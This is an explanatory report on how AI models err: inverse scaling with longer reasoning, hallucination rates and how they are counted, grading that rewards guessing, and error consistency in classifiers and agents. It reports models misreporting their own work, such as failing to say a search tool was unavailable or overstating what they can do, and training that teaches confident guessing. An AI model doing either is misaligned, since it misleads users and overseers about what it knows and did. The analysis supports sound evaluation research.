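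The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning in three ways. In one set-up, they gave the model a budget in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and told it to use the whole budget. In another, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the third, they gave a budget but told the model it did not have to use it all. The Claude models did worse on the counting questions with longer reasoning in all three set-ups, so the instruction to use the whole budget was not the only cause.

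The table shows the results for the first two set-ups on the main tasks. Three of the nine models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three came from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three had openly available parameters (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1).

| Tested by Gema and colleagues | Longer reasoning on request | Longer reasoning by the model's own choice |
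|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant statistics | Claude models got worse; o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect; o4-mini, Qwen3 and QwQ improved; R1 had no clear trend | Claude models, o4-mini and the three open models got worse; o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect |
| Counting, with irrelevant computer code | Claude models and Qwen3 got worse; OpenAI's models improved; QwQ and R1 were stable | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; the others changed little or had no clear trend |
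| Predicting students' grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse; Qwen3 improved; the others had no clear trend | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; the others mostly had no clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; the others had no clear trend | All nine got worse |

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most. On counting questions with five irrelevant statements, it dropped from about 70% for its shortest answers to about 30% for its longest.

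Results in the right-hand column need some caution, because a long answer may be a sign that the model is struggling. A model that makes a false start on a puzzle will probably write more and also be more likely to get the puzzle wrong. Comparing five attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not this effect. The left-hand column is better evidence of what extra thinking causes, because the researchers set the thinking budget.

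This matters most for the logic puzzles, which ask models to work out from clues who lives where or does what. When models chose how long to think, their longer attempts were worse in all nine cases. When the researchers asked for more thinking, four of the models improved and none clearly got worse. Gema and colleagues think that models left to choose explore too many possibilities and doubt correct deductions. That may be true, but the puzzle results don't establish that extra thinking does harm. The evidence is stronger for the counting questions with irrelevant statistics, on which the Claude models got worse in both columns.

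The grades task suggests that examples can keep longer reasoning from making answers worse. Models had to predict a student's grade from habits such as sleep, stress and hours of study. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models eight or 16 examples of real students made all of them more accurate, and the decline in accuracy with longer reasoning disappeared for all except o3-mini.

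OpenAI's o3 was hard to distract with irrelevant numbers, but it could be misled by trivial questions that the researchers wrote to look like famous puzzles. One gives a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often recognised the birthday problem and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding more irrelevant statements improved o3's performance, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Google DeepMind had used a question of this sort on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who relied on language models.

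### Where longer thinking did no harm

On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini each stayed about the same however long they were asked to think. One of the sets, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant information, though it is easier to ignore than the statistics in the counting task. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the arithmetic problems, less than on the counting questions, so the result doesn't show whether their accuracy would hold if they thought for much longer.

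The models were mainly vulnerable to irrelevant material that looked as if it might belong in a calculation. When the researchers replaced the statistics with remarks about philosophy, psychology or AI, accuracy never dropped by more than about two percentage points. This helps explain why longer thinking protected models from misleading text in OpenAI's earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, the prompt told the model which text to ignore, whereas in the counting task the model has to work this out itself.

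On the nine old prize tasks that Gema and colleagues tested, longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy or made no difference. The main exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, although reasoning for longer did not lower its accuracy further. On that task, o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning.

Gema and colleagues conclude that size and thinking time cause different failures. A larger model may remember a saying better and repeat it without considering the instruction. Longer thinking gives a model time to notice the instruction, but it can also lead the model to use a number it should ignore. The comparison is imperfect because the models that later tried the prize tasks were also newer and better trained than those in the original contest. Where they were nearly perfect from the start, longer thinking could improve little. Even so,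 a model that does well on the prize tasks can still fail to count two pieces of fruit.

### A lasting limit or a gap in training?

Most of the evidence suggests that inverse scaling is a gap in training rather than a fundamental limit. Seven of the eleven prize tasks had improved at least partly by the time models reached PaLM's size, and later models did very well on several of them. Giving the model a single example often reversed a decline, which suggests that it could do the task but had misunderstood what was being asked.

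Both sets of researchers were also looking for failures, so their results, like those from the questions about underwater lighters, don't show how often a user would encounter one. On most tasks, models have improved with both size and thinking time.

However, progress between 2023 and 2025, including reasoning training, made an older mistake rarer but did not prevent a new version of it. In 2023, GPT-4 completed a famous saying as usual when it had been told to change the ending. In 2025, o3 tried to solve a famous puzzle when it had been asked to count rooms. Both models responded to something familiar instead of to the request.

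Nobody can yet predict when a task will recover. McKenzie and colleagues thought that larger models would probably overcome distractor tasks and misleading examples. They were less sure that larger models would overcome strong priors and unwanted imitation, because a model has to learn both to predict text well. A recovery may also be temporary. When they tested one family of models at different points during training, performance on the pet question reversed several times.

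Inverse scaling is probably temporary on any particular task but likely to reappear on others. The longest thinking setting is therefore not necessarily the safest choice, especially for simple questions surrounded by irrelevant detail. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models at many different lengths of reasoning. The models they tested are all from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. If these newer models were trained on similar counting questions and still did worse on new ones when given more time, the case for a lasting limit would be much stronger.

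## Do reasoning models invent facts more often?

In April 2025, dozens of headlines said that OpenAI's newest reasoning models made up facts more often than its older ones. Researchers call a false or made-up claim a hallucination. The headlines were based on results from PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of how well models answer questions about people using publicly available facts. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1 and 14.8% for the smaller o3-mini. It was much higher for the newer models, at 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

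OpenAI (2025) published the new figures in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that accompanies their release. The card also reports that o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini. o3 therefore gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". It had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world, but it wrote that more research was needed to explain the o3 result.

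Model size explains at most part of o4-mini's hallucination rate, because o3-mini was also small and had the lowest rate of the four. According to its January 2025 system card, o3-mini answered only about 22% of PersonQA questions correctly, so it must have left well over half unanswered.

The difference between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. o3 had a hallucination rate of 51% and an accuracy of 49%, compared with 44% and 47% for o1. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved so many headlines and noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA.

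### Wrong answers as a share of what?

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and developers choose different denominators for it. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions:

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 40% | 21% |
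| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 80% |

The two models tie on wrong answers as a share of all questions. Model B looks twice as good on wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, which is the measure that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have been given. Model A looks much better on wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues also used this last measure, which doesn't reflect how often a model fails to answer correctly.

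OpenAI's system card does not state the denominator for PersonQA. If its two rates were shares of attempted questions, they would add up to about 100%, but o1's add up to 63%. They are probably shares of all questions, so o1 left about 37% unanswered. On that assumption, the other two rates can also be calculated from the card's figures.

| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not answered correctly |
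|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

o3 is worse than o1 on every measure, so the rise is not just a result of how OpenAI counted. But the choice of denominator changes how bad it looks. The rate rose by about 40% as a share of attempted questions, doubled as a share of all questions, and nearly tripled as a share of questions not answered correctly. On that last measure, o3 is even slightly worse than o4-mini.

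The table also helps explain what "more claims" meant. For every 100 questions, o3 left 29 fewer unanswered than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Only about 41% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with about 75% of o1's attempts. These are net changes, and o3 may also have corrected some of o1's mistakes and made new ones. Still, it looks as though o1 was mostly right to decline the questions it did, and o3 answered them anyway.

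### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's headline figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, came from a different kind of test, which used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. In thinking mode, GPT-5's share of false claims was 65% smaller than o3's, and its share of responses with a major false claim was 78% smaller.

These figures are hard to compare with PersonQA because a model that can look up a birth date doesn't have to remember it. But search wasn't the only reason for the improvement. On three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, GPT-5 in thinking mode made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without search.

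The clearest comparison is between the small version of GPT-5 and the older o4-mini, both small reasoning models from OpenAI. On SimpleQA without search, the small GPT-5 answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The two gave about the same number of right answers, but the newer one made about a third as many errors because it declined far more questions.

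The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't name the test. The numbers come from a table in OpenAI's launch announcement, which lists them as results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The table lists this benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

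The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. A model would fail such a test if, for example, it claimed that it could send an email when it couldn't. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is about 2.9, the two passages probably describe the same test. If so, the press figure does not measure invented facts about people and is not a continuation of the 16% and 33% from PersonQA.

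The figure changed on the day of the launch. IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Fortune, cites archived copies of the announcement that gave 4.2% early on and 2% at 5.20 that afternoon. OpenAI told reporters that most such results vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the testing software and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. Variation of a few points is large relative to a figure of 4.2%. Depending on which figure is used, the improvement on Sol could be a factor of three or six.

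OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a false claim by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra repeated that claim and how often it made any factual error. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and that the improvement was especially large when the models did little reasoning. So Astra's gain in accuracy does not seem to depend on reasoning for longer.

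OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that contained errors. This selection also favours new models, as with the ImageNet-A photographs, because earlier models had already failed on these exact conversations. Counting any error in the response reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the topics are still ones that older models found difficult.

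### An independent test with a harsh denominator

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects that models must answer from memory. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra, both at their highest reasoning effort. Astra's accuracy was also four percentage points higher.

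These figures are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Astra's 51% does not mean that it invents half of what it writes. Suppose Sol got 50 of 100 questions right and Astra got 54. Sol would answer 92% of its remaining 50 questions wrongly, or 46, and Astra would answer 51% of its remaining 46 wrongly, or about 23. Astra would make about half as many errors, mostly by declining questions that Sol would answer wrongly.

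The rate can also change quickly at other companies. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the test, at 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50%. All four of these models reason before they answer.

Sol's 92% suggests that progress has not been steady. Sol came out well over a year after o3, yet it almost always gave an answer when it did not know the right one. The low rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 did not mean that every later model would avoid guessing.

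### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this habit to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". The researchers examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under this scoring, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who pick the model with the best score will tend to pick one that guesses.

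They also explain why there are facts a model can only guess at. A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but a person's birthday follows no rule, and the training text may mention it only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they argue, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More text would help only if it repeated those facts. But a model that doesn't know a birthday can avoid the error by saying so.

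Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The test sets a confidence threshold, *t*, and gives

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should decline, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. If there were no penalty for wrong answers, even a model that is 1% sure should answer.

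On PersonQA, this scoring changes which model ranks higher. For every 100 questions, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47 if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o1 leads by 31 to 26. With a penalty of three, o1 scores −1 and o3 scores −40. The comparison is unfair to o3 in one respect, because neither model was told that wrong answers would lose points. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adapt to it.

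Their remedy works only if a model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. A model that puts its confidence at 90% for every question will answer everything, whatever the penalty. But it would score poorly, which would give its developer a reason to fix the problem. The remedy also depends on being adopted by the tests that companies compete on. Adding one more test of hallucination would change little if nine others still reward guessing.

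### How training can teach guessing

The incentive is stronger when the grading is part of the training. In DeepSeek's version of reasoning training, the algorithm compares the reward for each of 16 attempts with the group's average. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. It says "I don't know" in eight attempts and guesses in the other eight, and one guess happens to be right.

With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, the lucky guess has an advantage of about 3.87 and each other attempt about −0.26. The advantages of the eight guesses total about +2.1, and those of the eight admissions of ignorance about −2.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards guessing, although seven of its eight guesses were wrong. If all eight had been wrong, all 16 attempts would have had the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

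With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the same 16 attempts have the opposite effect. The eight guesses total about −6.4 and the eight admissions +6.4. Only the reward for a wrong answer has changed, not the training method.

Most reasoning training uses mathematics and programming problems with known answers. A model that practises only on these never sees a problem it should decline to answer.

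### Does reasoning training reduce willingness to abstain?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions that a model should not simply answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out necessary information. For example, a question might ask how many pens a shop has and give the number of boxes, but not the number of pens in each box.

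Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Models trained for reasoning were 24% worse at it on average than comparable models without that training, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem.

The reasoning models in these comparisons had learned mainly by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning. The result could therefore come from the examples they imitated, since few worked solutions show the solver giving up.

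Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested reinforcement learning directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained models on ordinary mathematics problems, then gave them problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. The training cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. When the researchers repeated the training with 10% unsolvable problems and rewarded models for declining them, the models regained much of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. They also became more careful with factual questions, which had not been part of the training.

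Other results suggest that reasoning training can reduce hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning model on factual questions. Models trained first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less than their predecessors, while models given only one of these stages tended to hallucinate more. This fits the *AbstentionBench* result, but suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training that precedes it.

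*TruthRL* (2025) changed the reward so that a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and declining to answer earned nothing. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so this is a fairly mild version of their idea, used in training and not only in testing.

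Tests that give the model the facts also produce conflicting evidence. The company Vectara asks models to summarise a document and counts the summaries that contain anything the document does not support. It found unsupported content in 14.3% of summaries by DeepSeek's R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, the model R1 was built from. But many of R1's additions were true. A lawyer who needs a faithful summary would still count them as errors, while someone who just wants correct information might not mind.

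### Reasoning training or particular models?

The rise in 2025 most likely came from particular models and how OpenAI trained them, and was not an inevitable effect of reasoning training. OpenAI reported that o1, which had reasoning training, hallucinated on 44% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, which had none. o3-mini and o4-mini were both small reasoning models released within three months of each other, but o4-mini's hallucination rate on PersonQA was more than three times as high. The small version of GPT-5 later made two-thirds fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, with almost as many right answers.

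The models in these comparisons differ in data, size and later training as well as in reasoning, so the comparisons can show that a reasoning model need not hallucinate more, but they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The controlled studies isolate it better, and they suggest that reasoning training makes a model guess more when the reward treats "I don't know" as a failure. This may have happened to o3, but OpenAI has not published how o3's training scored unanswered questions, so the explanation remains a well-supported guess.

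A model that declines half of all factual questions is safer but less useful, since it would have answered some of them correctly. The small GPT-5 got only about two fewer answers right per 100 questions than o4-mini. A stricter threshold for answering would lose more right answers, and a user brainstorming names for a character does not need the same threshold as a pharmacist checking a dose.

### Many invented facts are plausible

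Most hallucinations are not absurd errors. For example, a wrong birth year for a minor politician usually looks as sensible as the right one. Hallucination rates are therefore a poor measure of absurdity, and a model's rate could fall from 33% to 10% without changing the number of absurd errors.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten attempts it answered two or three. R1, the reasoning model, avoided this absurd error by spelling the word out. They also asked V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Spelling things out would not have helped with the birthday, because a model that lacks the date cannot work it out.

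Each of those dates was plausible, so anyone who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Comparing all three shows that at least two were invented.

When models invent facts about their own work, the errors are often closer to absurd. One test in Astra's system card gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. A human researcher who couldn't search for sources would be very unlikely to forget to say so. Readers may not notice anything wrong, though, because the answer itself can look reasonable.

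## Do the remaining errors become more human-like or more predictable?

A reviewer who can't spot an error by reading the answer may still find it by knowing where errors tend to occur. For example, an accountant checking a colleague's tax returns looks hardest at the cross-border pensions. The same approach would work for an AI system if its errors fell on the questions people find hard, or at least on the same questions every time, and researchers have measured both.

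### How to measure shared errors

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on completely different items. Two very accurate systems will also agree on most items simply because both are nearly always right. Error consistency corrects for this. It counts two decision-makers as agreeing on an item when both get it right or both get it wrong, and compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

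κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two respondents have accuracies p and q, their expected agreement by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa (κ) is negative when they share fewer errors than chance predicts, 0 when they share as many as chance predicts, and 1 when they err on exactly the same items.

Two observers who are each 90% accurate would be expected to agree by chance on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 86 of 100 items, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Each makes ten errors, and they share three, compared with the one expected by chance.

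Kappa does not depend on what the wrong answers are. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a cat and a model calls it a clock, the two still count as agreeing. A high value means people can guess where a model will fail, but its wrong answers could still be absurd.

### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this measure to vision in 2020, in *Beyond accuracy* (not the assessment study of the same name mentioned earlier). They compared 16 convolutional networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Most of the pictures were hard enough to cause many errors. Some were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

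On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, the classifier behind the ImageNet-A photographs. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.08, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the errors more human-like. If two observers were each 90% accurate, they would share about four errors out of ten at a κ of 0.33, and between one and two out of ten at 0.07.

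The networks agreed with each other far more than people did. The highest κ, 0.79 on line drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have quite different designs. Such agreement probably helps explain why DenseNet-121 also failed on the ImageNet-A photographs. Even CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with ResNet-50 and 0.07 with people.

Networks that performed better on ordinary photographs made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the conflicting pictures. On ordinary photographs, the better networks' errors were less like people's, but only two people took part in that test.

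### More training data, and a gap that stayed open

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). The models were trained on between one million and almost a billion images. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets.

More accurate models made errors closer to people's on five collections: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Training on far more data also narrowed the gap considerably on these collections. On sketches, a few models shared more errors with people than with standard classifiers. On the other twelve collections, which included rotated, noisy, low-contrast and falsely coloured pictures, the gap remained large, and more accurate models' errors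 were no closer to people's.

People were still more accurate than the models on the five collections, but less accurate on the twelve. This seems to be evidence against the idea that errors become human-like as models overtake people, but part of the pattern may come from the formula, because κ can't reach 1 when two accuracies differ. Suppose people get 70 of 100 pictures right, a model gets 90 right, and people also misread all ten pictures that the model gets wrong. κ is then only (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ 0.34, or 0.41.

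The amount of training data alone did not determine how human-like a model's errors were. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, and Noisy Student learned from 300 million images, many with labels generated by another model. Noisy Student was much more accurate than people overall, but its errors matched theirs poorly, while CLIP was close to people in both its accuracy and its errors. Geirhos and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP, and separately trained one with CLIP's method. Neither reproduced CLIP's results, which seem to depend on its training method combined with its transformer design.

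Later work on image models is less encouraging. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) reports that networks have become "worse" models of human vision as their accuracy on ImageNet has risen. It compares the image features that people and networks rely on, and does not measure κ. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) acknowledges that larger networks behave more like people in some experiments, but describes a growing body of research in which they are drifting away from human perception in several ways. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the 2022 paper's finding. All three use the same training method, the neural harmonizer, so they are closer to one line of evidence than to three.

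That method trains a network to use the features people use, and the researchers found that it improved the match without lowering accuracy. The drift therefore results from what developers choose to train for. In the 2022 study, the researchers also give superhuman accuracy on ImageNet as a possible explanation for the mismatch, and say they could not fully study the very largest models.

For language models, the comparison with people is rougher, and the evidence is mixed. Larger models made the same mistake as people about John's pets, but Zhou and colleagues found errors on questions that people expected to be easy, so a reviewer who skipped those questions would have missed some errors.

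### Constant errors and scattered errors

An error doesn't have to be human-like to be predictable. If a model always gets the same questions wrong in the same way, its users can learn which ones to watch. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is constant like this. They divided it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

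Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means almost all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

The coding tasks are the simplest example. The researchers had each model attempt every task 30 times and recorded which automatic tests its code passed. If a model passes a test in 40% of its attempts, the error is 0.6. The bias² is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the error-incoherence is 0.24 ÷ 0.6 = 0.4. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Across many tests, it is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass on another attempt.

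The models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Besides the coding tasks, they answered hard science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about their own attitudes to matters such as self-preservation. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

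Models can make absurd errors consistently or only occasionally. Of the 53 models that Wunderlich tested repeatedly on the car wash question, 33 were wrong every time and 15 were wrong only sometimes.

### Does longer reasoning scatter the errors?

On every kind of task, errors were more scattered on the questions where models reasoned for longer. This is partly because models reason longer about hard questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

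A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that this result might come from the questions rather than the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning can probably reach only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can reach more. If so, answers from long attempts would vary more, whichever model wrote them.

The experiment with reasoning budgets is a better test of cause, because the researchers controlled how much the models could think. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning seems to be mostly a symptom of questions the model answers inconsistently, much as it was for logic puzzles in Gema and colleagues' study of longer thinking. An unusually long attempt is still a useful warning that the next attempt may give a different answer, though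 it doesn't mean this one is wrong.

### Does size make errors more consistent?

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

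Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as variance falls. If a small model has a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and variance halves. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives a more extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would hardly ever be wrong but would count as almost completely incoherent.

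RobertM also disputes how the researchers described their results. He writes that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise, and that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent. But we can learn little about language models in use from either of those two. In one, 15 people drew up and ranked lists of AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions, some judging intelligence and others coherence. In the other, the researchers trained tiny networks, with at most five million parameters, to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a target. The third comparison,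 with Qwen3, had mixed results.

The two sides are closer on the wording. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that parts of the paper's accompanying blog post were "sloppy" and revised it. An earlier version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure simply "incoherence", which readers could easily take to mean muddled thinking. Another critic argues in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that even the narrower measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

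Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of much more capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM thinks the experiments can't support a conclusion about systems so different from the ones tested. Among today's models, larger ones make fewer mistakes on hard questions, but there is no good evidence that their remaining mistakes are more repeatable.

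### Asking more than once

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces scattered errors but not constant ones. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions, averaging the probabilities from up to 32 attempts. In theory, averaging E attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and their measurements matched this.

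For a model with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging four attempts would cut the variance to 0.075. Total error would fall from 0.4 to 0.175, and error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. With 32 attempts, the error would be about 0.11, nearly all of it bias, so more attempts would barely reduce it.

Averaging would not help the 33 models that always got the car wash question wrong. Combining different models may also help less than hoped, because research that Hägele and colleagues cite suggests that larger language models increasingly make the same errors as each other. The method suits questions better than actions, since an agent that deletes the wrong file on its first attempt can't average that attempt with 31 others.

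### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents also show inconsistency most clearly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, running every task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles requests such as refunds and booking changes for a simulated airline. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24.

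They measured outcome consistency as

average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. If an airline's agent correctly approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Two customers with identical cases could then get opposite decisions.

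The researchers measured other aspects of reliability too, and found that these had improved by very different amounts.

| Tested by Rabanser and colleagues | Results in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome when a task is repeated | Little improvement |
| Same performance when an instruction is reworded | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Coping with failed tools and changed data formats | Most models already close to the maximum |
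| Calibration | Noticeable improvement |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules of the task | Clear improvement |

The rules included checking a customer's identity before changing a booking and refusing unauthorised changes. The most capable model from each company broke them least often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model checked for violations, so it may have reported some wrongly and missed others.

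Larger models were generally better calibrated and better at following rules, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning training, although they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. The comparison may slightly understate reasoning models' consistency, because the researchers turned off randomness in word choice for models that allowed it, and reasoning models don't. The study used only one software set-up per benchmark and did not include the strongest models of September 2026.

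### Five successes in a row

An average success rate can make an agent sound more dependable than it is. If an agent succeeds at a task in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or about 59%. For a 90% chance of five successes, it would need to succeed in about 98% of runs.

How an agent's failures are distributed matters as much as how many there are. Suppose two agents each average 90% over 100 tasks, and each attempts every task five times. The first always fails the same ten tasks and never the others, so it gets 90 tasks right on all five attempts. The second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so it gets only about 59 tasks right all five times. The first agent's owner can find out which ten tasks it can't do and stop assigning them to it, but the second agent's owner can't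 do the same because it could fail at any task.

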